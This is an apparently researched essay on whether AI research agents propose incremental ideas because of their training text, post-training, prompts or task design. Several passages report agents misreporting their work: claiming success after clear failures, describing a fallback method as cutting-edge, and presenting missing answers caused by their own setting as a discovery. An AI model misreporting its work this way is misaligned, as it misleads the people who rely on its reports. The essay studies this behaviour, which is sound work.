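# Do AI models propose incremental research because they learned from the typical machine learning paper?

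## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Large language models learn to write from large amounts of human text, including many scientific papers. Researchers now use them to suggest ideas, write code, run experiments and draft papers, often in machine learning, the field that produced the models. The models' ideas tend to be competent but close to existing work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas.

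Much published work is incremental, meaning that it makes a small change to an existing method or question and keeps its assumptions. One explanation for why AI models propose incremental research is that they learned about research from such papers and so propose similar work. This argument has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Most machine learning papers report a modest gain on a benchmark, a fixed task and score on which researchers compare methods. The relevant evidence is what reviewers and employers reward, whether science has become less disruptive, and how the authors of landmark papers first presented them.
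2. Failed experiments and open-ended explorations mostly go unpublished. Studies of publication bias, the tendency for successful results to appear and failed ones to stay unseen, indicate how much is missing.
3. A model trained to predict text reproduces the distribution of that text, meaning the kinds of things people write in the proportions in which they write them. Cases where an imitator outperforms those it learned from show whether this sets a ceiling.
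4. Later training does not undo this. Comparisons of a model before and after such training test the step, as do attempts to teach models from citations, editors' decisions and expert judgments.
5. The research proposals of these models are therefore incremental. Researchers can check this directly by setting AI proposals beside published papers.

Even if AI models do propose incremental research, learning from the typical machine learning paper may not be the reason. They might propose small ideas because users ask for feasible ones, or because the people who rate their answers prefer familiar ones, whatever the papers contain. Showing that AI proposals are incremental therefore provides little evidence about the cause.

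### Benchmarks and the typical paper

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and testing, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The score is the share of test images that a program gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

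The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score published so far. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, use the phrase for the models that achieve that score. Suppose the best image classifier scores 91.2% on some benchmark. A team adds one component, the new version scores 91.6%, and the team publishes the component as its contribution. According to the argument, this is the modal paper, meaning the most common kind in the field.

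DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, adopted this format of shared tasks with unseen test data in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that a new algorithm was then justified only if it beat the state of the art. They call this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that the field has advanced mainly through competition for higher rankings. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that used a single benchmark, CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships.

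Such counts show that benchmarks are everywhere, but they don't measure the size of the gains, which can be large. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that predict the structure of proteins, and those models became known for far outperforming every earlier method on a benchmark. The evidence that the usual paper's gains are modest is mostly researchers' own accounts. Raffel, in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, observes that most projects end with promising but not groundbreaking results, and that a researcher who has spent a year on one will understandably try to publish it anyway. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that much of the field puts scores ahead of understanding. Raji and colleagues credit shared tasks with letting researchers track steady progress even when major breakthroughs were rare.

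Researchers seldom describe in the finished paper what they tried first and abandoned. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran four attempts at automated machine learning research, three of which failed. They argue that training text lacks records of failed attempts and the working knowledge that experienced researchers take for granted.

### How a model learns from text

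The first and largest phase of training is imitation training. The model receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a huge body of text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introductory essay, calls the resulting program a base model. It continues whatever text it receives by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

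The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token, and the bar means "given what came before". Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training text. The average is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to the true frequency with which it follows its context. This is what it means for a model to "reproduce the distribution" of its text. Real models only approximate this, and they have to continue contexts that nobody has written before.

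A base model learns to imitate many kinds of author rather than one blended style, and what it writes depends on the text that came before. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a LessWrong essay, argues that to predict Abraham Lincoln's writing well, a model needs some representation of what he believed and how he reasoned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly describes base models as having learned to simulate many different characters. So a request that reads like the opening of a hurried workshop paper should bring a different continuation from one that reads like the notebook of an exceptional scientist. A bare request for "a research idea" doesn't specify the kind of author, so the more common kinds are more likely.

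Sampling temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Because temperature works on one token at a time, always picking the most likely token does not necessarily produce the most likely complete proposal, let alone the most common type of proposal in the literature.

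The temperature setting also limits what an experiment can show. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose between pairs of research directions, taking one answer at temperature zero for each ordering of a pair. The results show each model's most likely choice but not how often it would choose the other direction.

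### The mean, the mode and a random draw

"Models imitate the literature" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from people meaning different ones. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 70 add a component and report a small gain, 25 analyse existing methods or supply new data, and 5 open a new line of work.

A mean can be calculated only for something measured in numbers, such as citations. If the five pioneering papers receive most of the citations, the mean is far above the typical paper's count, and perhaps no paper in the field is near it. People who say that a model can only produce "average" research are usually talking about quality, but a model doesn't average the quality of papers when it predicts text.

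The mode is the most common kind of paper. A model that imitated the mode would propose a small benchmark gain every time, and the other 30 papers would have no effect on its proposals. The strong version of the claim requires models to behave roughly this way.

A random draw picks one of the 100 papers with equal chance. Most draws would again be small gains, but about five in every hundred would have the form of a new line of work. These might not contain a good idea, because imitating the style of a landmark paper is easier than having an idea that deserves one. Someone would still have to recognise the good proposals among the hundred. Even so, an imitator that drew at random would be as varied as the papers it learned from, and anyone willing to generate many proposals and select among them could do much better than the typical paper.

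Imitation training by itself, with sampling at a temperature of one, aims to produce each kind of idea about as often as it appears in the training text. There is some evidence that the assistants people use neither match those proportions nor favour the most common kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) sorted ideas into seven kinds according to the gap in knowledge that motivated them. Connecting separate bodies of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, which came from published papers, and between 47.1% and 64.2% of the ideas from nine models. Models that matched the published proportions would have stayed near 12%. Connection also can't be the most common kind among the human ideas, because the largest of seven categories must hold at least a seventh of the total, or 14.3%. The task may have encouraged the models to make connections,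 because it gave each one several related papers and asked for gaps across them. Still, the result is hard to explain as simple copying of the published mix.

### What post-training adds

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions if the text would plausibly continue that way. Developers therefore train it further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, and on rewards for success at tasks. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes this post-training as promoting responses in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. Because post-training changes what the model tends to say, it could make the model's research proposals either less or more like the typical machine learning paper.

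*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that human raters tend to favour answers to which base models already assign high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Training on those ratings could plausibly shift a model from sampling across its range of answers towards giving the most likely one, a loss of variety called mode collapse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger base models produce no less varied output than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models produce less varied output than smaller post-trained ones. It also found that more post-training examples reduced variety further.

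The effect of training on the variety of a model's output is not uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 models from the openly released Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks, across their stages of training, and found that how much variety the same training method removed depended on the data used earlier in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose output is more varied than their target. Variety does not imply ambition, because a model could offer a hundred different ideas that are all small.

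These findings fit poorly with the original argument. If a base model would sample the full range of the literature and post-training narrowed that range, the proposals would still be typical, but much of the cause would be the raters and data used in post-training. In their January paper, Trehan and Chopra reported that their agents kept announcing success after clear failures, a related fault that they suspected came from post-training rewards for being agreeable.

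### Research taste and the parts of a project

Research taste is the judgment of which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Several recent studies measure it, but they do not all measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues use the term for a profile of the kinds of gaps and contributions that a source tends to produce over many attempts. By that definition, every model has a taste, good or bad. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) uses the term for the skill of telling which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known.

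Models are not equally good at choosing a problem, choosing an approach, and carrying out the work, so it helps to consider these separately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents (models that act over many steps with tools) the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering. They also proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

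Newer models look much stronger when they have a clear score to aim at. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set the research problem in advance and gave the coding to a separate agent, so that only the design and interpretation of experiments varied. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts while using computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is good evidence of skill in choosing experiments where feedback is quick, but the model did not choose what to study.

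When agents can choose their own research questions, they mostly stay near their starting point. Kanke gave them a recent paper and let them decide what to study; 66% of the experiments built on the paper and 5% opened a new direction. The second choice is how to approach a problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals based on literature up to 2025 with the papers that researchers published in 2026, and found much more overlap in problems and motivations than in concrete approaches. The claim about incremental research concerns the choice of question and the choice of approach, so skill at carrying out experiments neither supports nor refutes it.

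### Why it matters for automated research

Several AI companies want AI to do a growing share of AI research, including safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers on one open safety problem that humans had chosen: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They present automation as a way to pursue promising directions that the field has too few researchers to cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use agents internally. By Kanke's account, it found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas.

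A model that proposes incremental research can still be very useful if people keep setting the agenda, and much useful research is incremental. Incremental proposals become more of a problem the longer an agent works unsupervised. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes loops in which an agent changes some code, trains briefly and keeps whatever improves the score. Without outside direction, such a loop tends to settle into local refinements of its current best version.

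Forecasts of AI progress also depend on this question. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of improving taste into an existing forecasting model. The probability of a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that skill at experiments on a given problem carries over to frontier research. The claim about incremental proposals casts doubt on whether that skill extends to deciding which problems are worth the experiments.

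## The case that models inherit the ambition of the papers they read

Anyone who learns a field from its papers learns its facts and also how large a question researchers usually ask, how much improvement is enough to publish, and which assumptions nobody defends. The strongest version of the view that models inherit the literature's ambition is that imitation training passes on these habits along with the knowledge. A model could then know everything in the papers and still propose only the next small step.

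### Excellent students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models, made a prominent argument along these lines in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf replied that he expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

He reasons partly from his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, and he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. The only ideas he could invent that were not already in a book were each "a rather useless variation of a known theory". He came to suspect that being good at school was part of the problem, because he found it hard to question what he had learned.

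Wolf thinks developers are building students of the same kind. He says models do "manifold filling", meaning they fill the gaps between things people already know. Breakthroughs, he says, start from a question that goes against accepted knowledge. Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun when scholars of his day believed the opposite, or as Wolf puts it, "despite all his training dataset". Einstein began special relativity by assuming that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which defied common sense. Wolf estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year and account for most scientific progress, while the rest is "mostly noise".

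Wolf also anticipates the objection that AI has already been creative. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with the help of a move, the 37th of the second game, that astonished experts. Wolf considers the move an excellent answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and says that matching Einstein's achievement would mean inventing a game as good as Go. He applies the same standard to mathematics. He expected models to produce an unusually elegant proof soon, but said in advance that this would not count, whereas finding a link between separate fields that opens a new area of research would. AI's success at proving existing conjectures therefore does not refute him.

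### Rare ideas and contradicted ideas

Wolf's concern is whether a model can question what its training text agrees on. The argument from the modal paper is about how often each kind of paper appears in that text, so either could be right without the other. If half of all machine learning papers opened new questions, a model that copied this mix would propose new questions half the time, but Wolf could still object that none of them challenged anything the field takes for granted. Conversely, a paper that reports a benchmark gain can achieve it by dropping an assumption everyone shared.

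The two problems would also need different remedies. Generating many proposals and choosing among them can find an idea that is merely rare, but it would help much less with an idea that nearly all the text contradicts, because the model would give that idea almost no probability.

CRISPR, one of Wolf's own examples, fits his argument less well. Biologists knew it as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal put a known mechanism to a new use, and models readily make connections. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, connecting separate bodies of work motivated a far larger share of model ideas than of published ones. If models could not have made the CRISPR proposal, the likelier reason is that they could not tell which of many possible connections was worth pursuing.

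The essay's evidence is history and autobiography, and it doesn't measure what models propose. It gives a second cause besides the training text: developers want helpful, compliant assistants and train for them. Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it has not seen, to check whether it begins to produce the questions that lead to that discovery.

He came closer to an argument from frequency a few months later, in a *Fortune* interview. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, quotes him as saying that models are "just trying to predict the most likely thing", whereas in discovery and art people want the most interesting thing. Taken literally, the quotation describes sampling at a temperature of zero. Sampling at temperatures between zero and one is less extreme, and a small calculation shows how strongly it could favour the common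 type of paper.

### How sampling could exaggerate the common type

The following figures are invented. Suppose 70% of the papers in a field report benchmark gains, 20% analyse existing methods and 10% ask new questions. Suppose also that a model has learned these shares exactly, and that it makes a proposal by drawing once from the three types. Write pᵢ for the share of type i. At temperature T, the probability of drawing that type is

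pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares each share to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. It then divides each square by their sum, 0.54, which gives about 91%, 7% and 2%.

| Type of paper | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | 70% | 91% | 99.3% |
| Analysis | 20% | 7% | 0.7% |
| New question | 10% | 2% | 0.04% |

In a batch of 20 independently drawn proposals, the chance of at least one new question is about 88% at T = 1 and about 31% at T = 0.5. In this way, a model trained on a literature with a sizable minority of ambitious papers could end up almost never proposing one.

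The calculation depends most on treating a proposal as one draw over types of paper. Real programs apply temperature to single tokens, which can reverse the result. Keep the same invented shares, but suppose that benchmark papers are split evenly among ten different first words, while all analyses begin with one word and all new questions with another. Each benchmark opening then has a probability of 7%, against 20% for the analysis opening and 10% for the new-question opening. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities, with the type fixed after the first word, gives about 49% benchmark gains, 40% analyses and 10% new questions. At a temperature of zero, every proposal would be an analysis. Lowering the temperature reduces the share of the most common type here because it favours common wordings, and the benchmark papers are spread over many.

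The argument also holds only if the model's probabilities match the published shares, the temperature is below one, and the user accepts the first proposal. The probabilities may not match, because the training text includes much besides papers, and both post-training and the wording of the request can change them.

### What happened when agents did the research

For a case study published in January 2026, Trehan and Chopra built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a project from an idea to the outline of a paper. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. The idea agent combined pairs of papers from a pool of more than 135. Language models then reviewed the ideas, the researchers asked people who had written the original papers for advice, and four ideas went forward.

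| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Getting agents to coordinate without prior practice together | Failed during execution |
| Planning by tree search inside a world model, a learned simulation of an environment | Failed at evaluation |
| Training a world model on perceptual similarity instead of exact reconstruction | Failed at evaluation |
| Detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, from inconsistency in its answers | Accepted at the Agents4Science 2025 conference |

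Two of the six faults that Trehan and Chopra list sound like direct support for the inheritance view, but the first, "bias on training data", mostly concerns software. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service after the instructions had given it the current one. It installed an old version of a library for the card game Hanabi when the plan was to search for the newest, and it assumed standard column names for a dataset that used others. After an error, it often attributed the error to the library and went back to the old version. These examples show that the agents favoured what was common in their training text when coding, even against explicit instructions, but not that a model prefers common kinds of paper.

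The case study quotes a remark that comes closer to making this case. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on problems posed by Paul Erdős with the help of GPT-5 Pro, found models "overly confident in the power of existing methods". This didn't surprise them, because mathematicians seldom write down why an obvious strategy fails. They attribute the overconfidence to what the literature leaves out, and a field full of ambitious papers could leave out the same things.

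The second fault is a lack of scientific taste, by which Trehan and Chopra mean poor experimental design. In the tree-search project, the agents proposed a hypothesis too simple to support any conclusion, set a depth parameter of 50,000 that added computation without scientific value, and ran the experiment with a single random seed. In the other world-model project, the agents planned to train on a fixed set of recorded data, although the method they were building on has to learn from fresh interaction. These mistakes would ruin a bold project as easily as a modest one. In their summary, Trehan and Chopra do say that future systems need taste that can separate meaningful contributions from trivial ones, but they did not measure it.

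A third fault, which they call implementation drift, bears more directly on ambition. When training the tree-search planner hit time limits, the coding agent replaced the planner with a simpler, more familiar method and described the change as in line with cutting-edge research. Some research by AI models may therefore become conventional after the idea is proposed, when an agent meets an obstacle and falls back on a method it can get to run.

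The one success among the four attempts does not fit the inheritance view well. The jailbreak detector failed its first tests, and the system investigated why. The detector treated consistent responses as a sign that nothing was wrong, but a well-aligned model refuses harmful requests in nearly identical words. The resulting paper explained this negative result and did not report a benchmark gain. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, which required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra attribute the project's success to its simplicity, since it needed no model training. The study covered four ideas, with no controlled comparisons and models from 2025, so it cannot establish how common such outcomes are. Its idea agent was instructed to combine two papers, so the ideas also reveal little about what a model would propose on its own.

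### Reused ideas and first attempts

Newer models fit the view more closely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

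The reliance on first attempts matters for the temperature example because a model can be more ambitious than its typical idea only if it generates many ideas and discards the ordinary ones. If it also rates its own work above better alternatives, asking it to choose from a larger batch may not help much. But Hong's findings do not establish that the models reused the most common type of idea, since an existing idea can be unusual. Epoch's work also consists largely of reports and data analysis, where a proposal modelled on the typical machine learning paper would often be out of place.

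*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's tests of slightly older models, which could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. This resembles the design failures in the case study more than a lack of ambition.

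A small result can also come from lack of ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a machine learning technique that would match the gain from a human-written paper the models had not seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The task called for a new method and a better score, as in the typical machine learning paper, and the models still fell far short. Someone who saw only the finished work might conclude that the models had aimed low.

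### What the view predicts

The inheritance view can be tested if it is stated as a claim about proposals rather than results. It then predicts that the most common type of published paper will be even more common among AI proposals. If 70% of recent papers in a field report benchmark gains, noticeably more than 70% of AI proposals for that field should aim at one. A fair test would classify papers and proposals by the same rules and use a prompt that does not favour any type, as an instruction to combine two papers might. Similarity to earlier work needs a separate measure, because a proposal can closely resemble existing papers without being of the most common type.

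If each type of paper made up the same share of the models' proposals as of published papers, that would support plain imitation but not the stronger claim that models exaggerate the typical paper. If the typical type made up a much smaller share of the proposals than of published papers, that would count against both claims. Even if every proposal were small, something other than the frequency of paper types would have to explain why.

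Finding the predicted excess would not show what caused it, but comparing fields would help separate the explanations. If a model inherits its ambition from the literature, it should propose too many analyses or datasets in a field where most papers are analyses or new datasets, even when the request is worded the same way across fields.

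## The case that the training text is not the problem

Some people who don't blame the training text think a model trained on ordinary papers can propose excellent research if asked in the right way. Others accept that the proposals are incremental but blame post-training, the prompts or the tasks. Still others see no defect, because they think nearly all good research consists of small improvements and new combinations.

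### What a model must learn in order to predict

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a next-token predictor might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He proposed asking a capable enough model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He argued that even if no such person exists, a model that had learned how people's thoughts lead to what they write could extrapolate to what someone far more able than any of them would do.

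Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) explains why predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is a similar problem, because the authors recorded what happened and the model has to work it out in advance. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same asymmetry to argue that models are not limited to the abilities of the smartest human authors. The argument is about what training rewards, and a real model may fall far short of that. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers no longer train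 models on prediction alone.

The argument extends to research. The training text contains landmark papers, reviews that dismiss a paper as trivial, and histories of how a field gave up a mistaken assumption. A model that predicts a harsh review well needs some grasp of what makes a paper trivial. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a capable predictor has to model both a text's author and the world around that author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For a machine learning paper, those surroundings include the reviewers its authors had to satisfy. A model would then write the typical paper when nothing in the request calls for a better one.

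The strongest form of this view is hard to refute. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) says that when we claim a language model "cannot" do something, we mean only that nobody has yet found a simulated character who can. If so, no number of failed prompts could prove that a model lacks the ability to propose ambitious research. Only prompts that produce ideas that are both good and unusual can settle the question.

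Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, released autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the model's score. A Hacker News user described mentioning Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of AI systems that model the world, to an agent working on such a project. The agent started adding a "causal world-state mixer" to the model. Mentioning LeCun had led the agent to a much less routine idea, but the user later reported that it was a poor fit.

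### Post-training that rewards familiar answers

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) argues that training on human preferences narrows the hypotheses a model offers. Its example is the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions in batteries, where two families, LLZO and NASICON, dominate the published work. Experts who rate a model's answers know that literature too, so their ratings may push the model further towards those families.

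To look for such narrowing, they gave 12 models from four providers 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For the materials papers, answers from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

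The convergence is striking, but it doesn't establish the cause, because models from different companies have also learned from much of the same text, and every model received the same paper. Bisht and colleagues count the training text among the causes, because it leaves out failures and teaches the consensus of each field.

The effect of post-training may be hard to reverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings does not remove the raters' preference for conventional answers, because even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a finding that raising the sampling temperature cannot restore variety lost in training.

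Rewards for completing tasks could have a similar effect. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that developers take inspiration from evaluations when they design training tasks, because they want good results at release. He suggested this might be why models do better on tests than in real use. Training on such tasks could also teach a model to treat research as raising a score, even if few of the papers in its training text did so.

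The cleanest test would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same research request, worded so that the base model would continue it with a proposal. If the base model's proposals matched the mix of published papers and the post-trained model's covered a narrower range, post-training would be responsible for the difference. If both models proposed work like the typical paper equally often, the training text would be the more likely cause.

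Post-training can also improve proposals. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack training signals showing how a good idea emerges from earlier work. For each of about 14,000 published papers, they had a language model reconstruct which five to seven earlier works shaped it, what each contributed, and which gap they left. They asked some researchers to check such reconstructions of their own papers, and 16 of the 20 who replied were satisfied. The team then trained models to write proposals from the earlier works alone. In the most effective version, a judge model rewarded each proposal for meeting criteria drawn from the real paper, such as identifying the gap the paper addressed.

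The resulting ideas were better, and the material came from ordinary conference and journal papers. So published papers contain lessons about forming ideas that imitation training does not teach. But the judge rewarded proposals for resembling already published research, so this is weak evidence that a model could become more ambitious than its sources.

### Requests that supply papers and ask for a gap

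Much of what researchers know about AI proposals comes from one kind of request. *MIRAI* (2026) describes most systems as giving a model a topic or some papers to start from and asking for novel directions. Someone who gives a model six similar papers and asks what is missing should expect an answer close to those papers.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of human and model ideas illustrates the problem. They described each model in its prompt as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", told it to rely only on the papers supplied, and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". The models proposed far more syntheses than the human authors, who had no such instructions and could draw on failed attempts, conversations with colleagues and plans made over years.

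However, the preference persisted when Chen and colleagues changed the wording. Giving two models more information did not help either. In a test with 1,000 papers, they moved slightly further from the human mix of ideas when they worked from their own summaries of the full text of the earlier works instead of from abstracts.

Letting the models reason at length before answering strengthened the preference. The share of ideas motivated by connecting separate bodies of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model's training text was the same in both conditions. The mix of proposals therefore depends on how people run a model, and the proportions in its training text alone cannot explain it.

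Low sampling temperature doesn't seem to be the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini ran at a temperature of one, yet its mix of motivations was further from the human mix than that of seven of the other eight models.

To separate the effect of the request from that of the training text, researchers could keep the model fixed and change the request. One version might supply no papers, and another might ask which assumption shared by the papers is most likely to be false. They could also give experienced researchers the same six abstracts and the same instruction. If those researchers also proposed mostly syntheses, the cause would be the request.

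### Fixed scores and short budgets

An agent has little reason to question a number it has been told to improve within minutes. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents in this position in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. The researchers divided the work among specialists in areas such as architecture, data and optimisation, all running on Claude Opus 4.7. Each specialist proposed a change, edited the training code and submitted it to a scoring program that it could not alter. The next specialist saw a record of what earlier ones had tried, and nobody intervened during the search.

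| Task | Main changes | Score at start and end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a program and model under 16 MB, trained in ten minutes | Small changes to attention, the training objective and compression | 1.0810 to 1.0722 bits per byte (lower is better) | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model within 90 minutes | Faster attention code, then more training text in the time saved | 0.1618 to 0.2244 on the CORE benchmark (higher is better) | +38.7% |
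| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: reach 96% accuracy on small images quickly | Fewer progress checks, a shorter schedule and a faster warm-up | 26.36 to 25.15 seconds | −4.59% |

The three percentages measure different things, so the large one doesn't mean the idea behind it was bolder. Parameter Golf started from a record on a public leaderboard, where even a small gain is hard to achieve, while NanoChat-D12 started from an unmodified public recipe. Across the three tasks, 45 of 1,197 trials set a new best score.

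Ning and colleagues state that the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing "as structurally novel as the original Transformer", the 2017 design behind current language models. Almost no human paper would meet that standard either. The tasks also gave such an idea little chance, because a new design would have had to beat a heavily tuned one within minutes, on its first attempts.

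They report that 13.1% of the trials concerned architecture, as evidence that the agents did more than adjust settings. But this share mostly reflects how they divided the work among specialists. One specialist in ten handled architecture in the largest task, and one in five did in the other two. If every specialist had submitted equally often, about 12.5% of the trials would have concerned architecture. The reported share is therefore weak evidence of what the agents would choose to study.

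The control experiments show the effect of instructions more clearly. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, the ten specialists produced the equivalent of about 135 distinct ideas, judged by wording, while ten agents with identical instructions produced about 41. Both groups used the same underlying model, so varying the instructions more than tripled the variety of ideas, though it did not take them beyond known techniques.

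Karpathy noticed similar behaviour in autoresearch, agreeing in simonpure's thread that many of its changes adjusted existing settings, though he had deliberately not refined the instructions yet. He wrote that models seem "cagy" and "scared" on open-ended problems. He put the lack of novel research down to "half capability issue and half skill issue", apparently meaning the user's skill at directing the agents. He had some early success with a "chief scientist" agent that reviewed results, looked for related papers and planned long lists of experiments for others to run. Another user pointed out that one of the program's accepted improvements was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A program that keeps every gain will keep such a change even though it involves no research idea.

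Larger versions of this process could filter out ambitious ideas too. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's prediction that all the leading labs will have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". An idea that helps only large models would fail at the first stage.

An experiment could test how much the task matters by keeping the model and its instructions the same while extending the budget or replacing the score with an open question. Existing results are mixed. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave six days and an open question came close to the human authors' directions, but Kanke's agents rarely opened a new direction even though they could choose their own question. The paper that Kanke's agents started from may partly explain their result.

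### Incremental work as normal research

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that almost all research improves on existing work or combines existing concepts, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. They think this is especially true of machine learning, and that more innovative research does the same with concepts that are more abstract or come from more distant fields. If so, a model that proposes combinations is doing what researchers do. It can also search more papers than a person can read and, where results come quickly, try many ideas with little effort, which might make up for weaker judgment about each one.

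Bisht and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of AI scientists, accept part of this. They note that Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability theory and electrical engineering, and think that language models can make connections of this kind. Their counterexample is Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have dismissed the pattern as an error. But Shechtman's discovery began with a measurement, so the example is more about how researchers respond to a surprising result than about what they propose.

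The ideas in published papers are often small too. Chen and colleagues found that 9.13% of human ideas mainly replaced one component or mechanism, compared with 0.92% of ideas from the two models they examined most closely. The models were more likely than people to combine broad topics and less likely to change something specific. This evidence suggests that the models' proposals are weak more because they are vague about what to change and why than because they are small.

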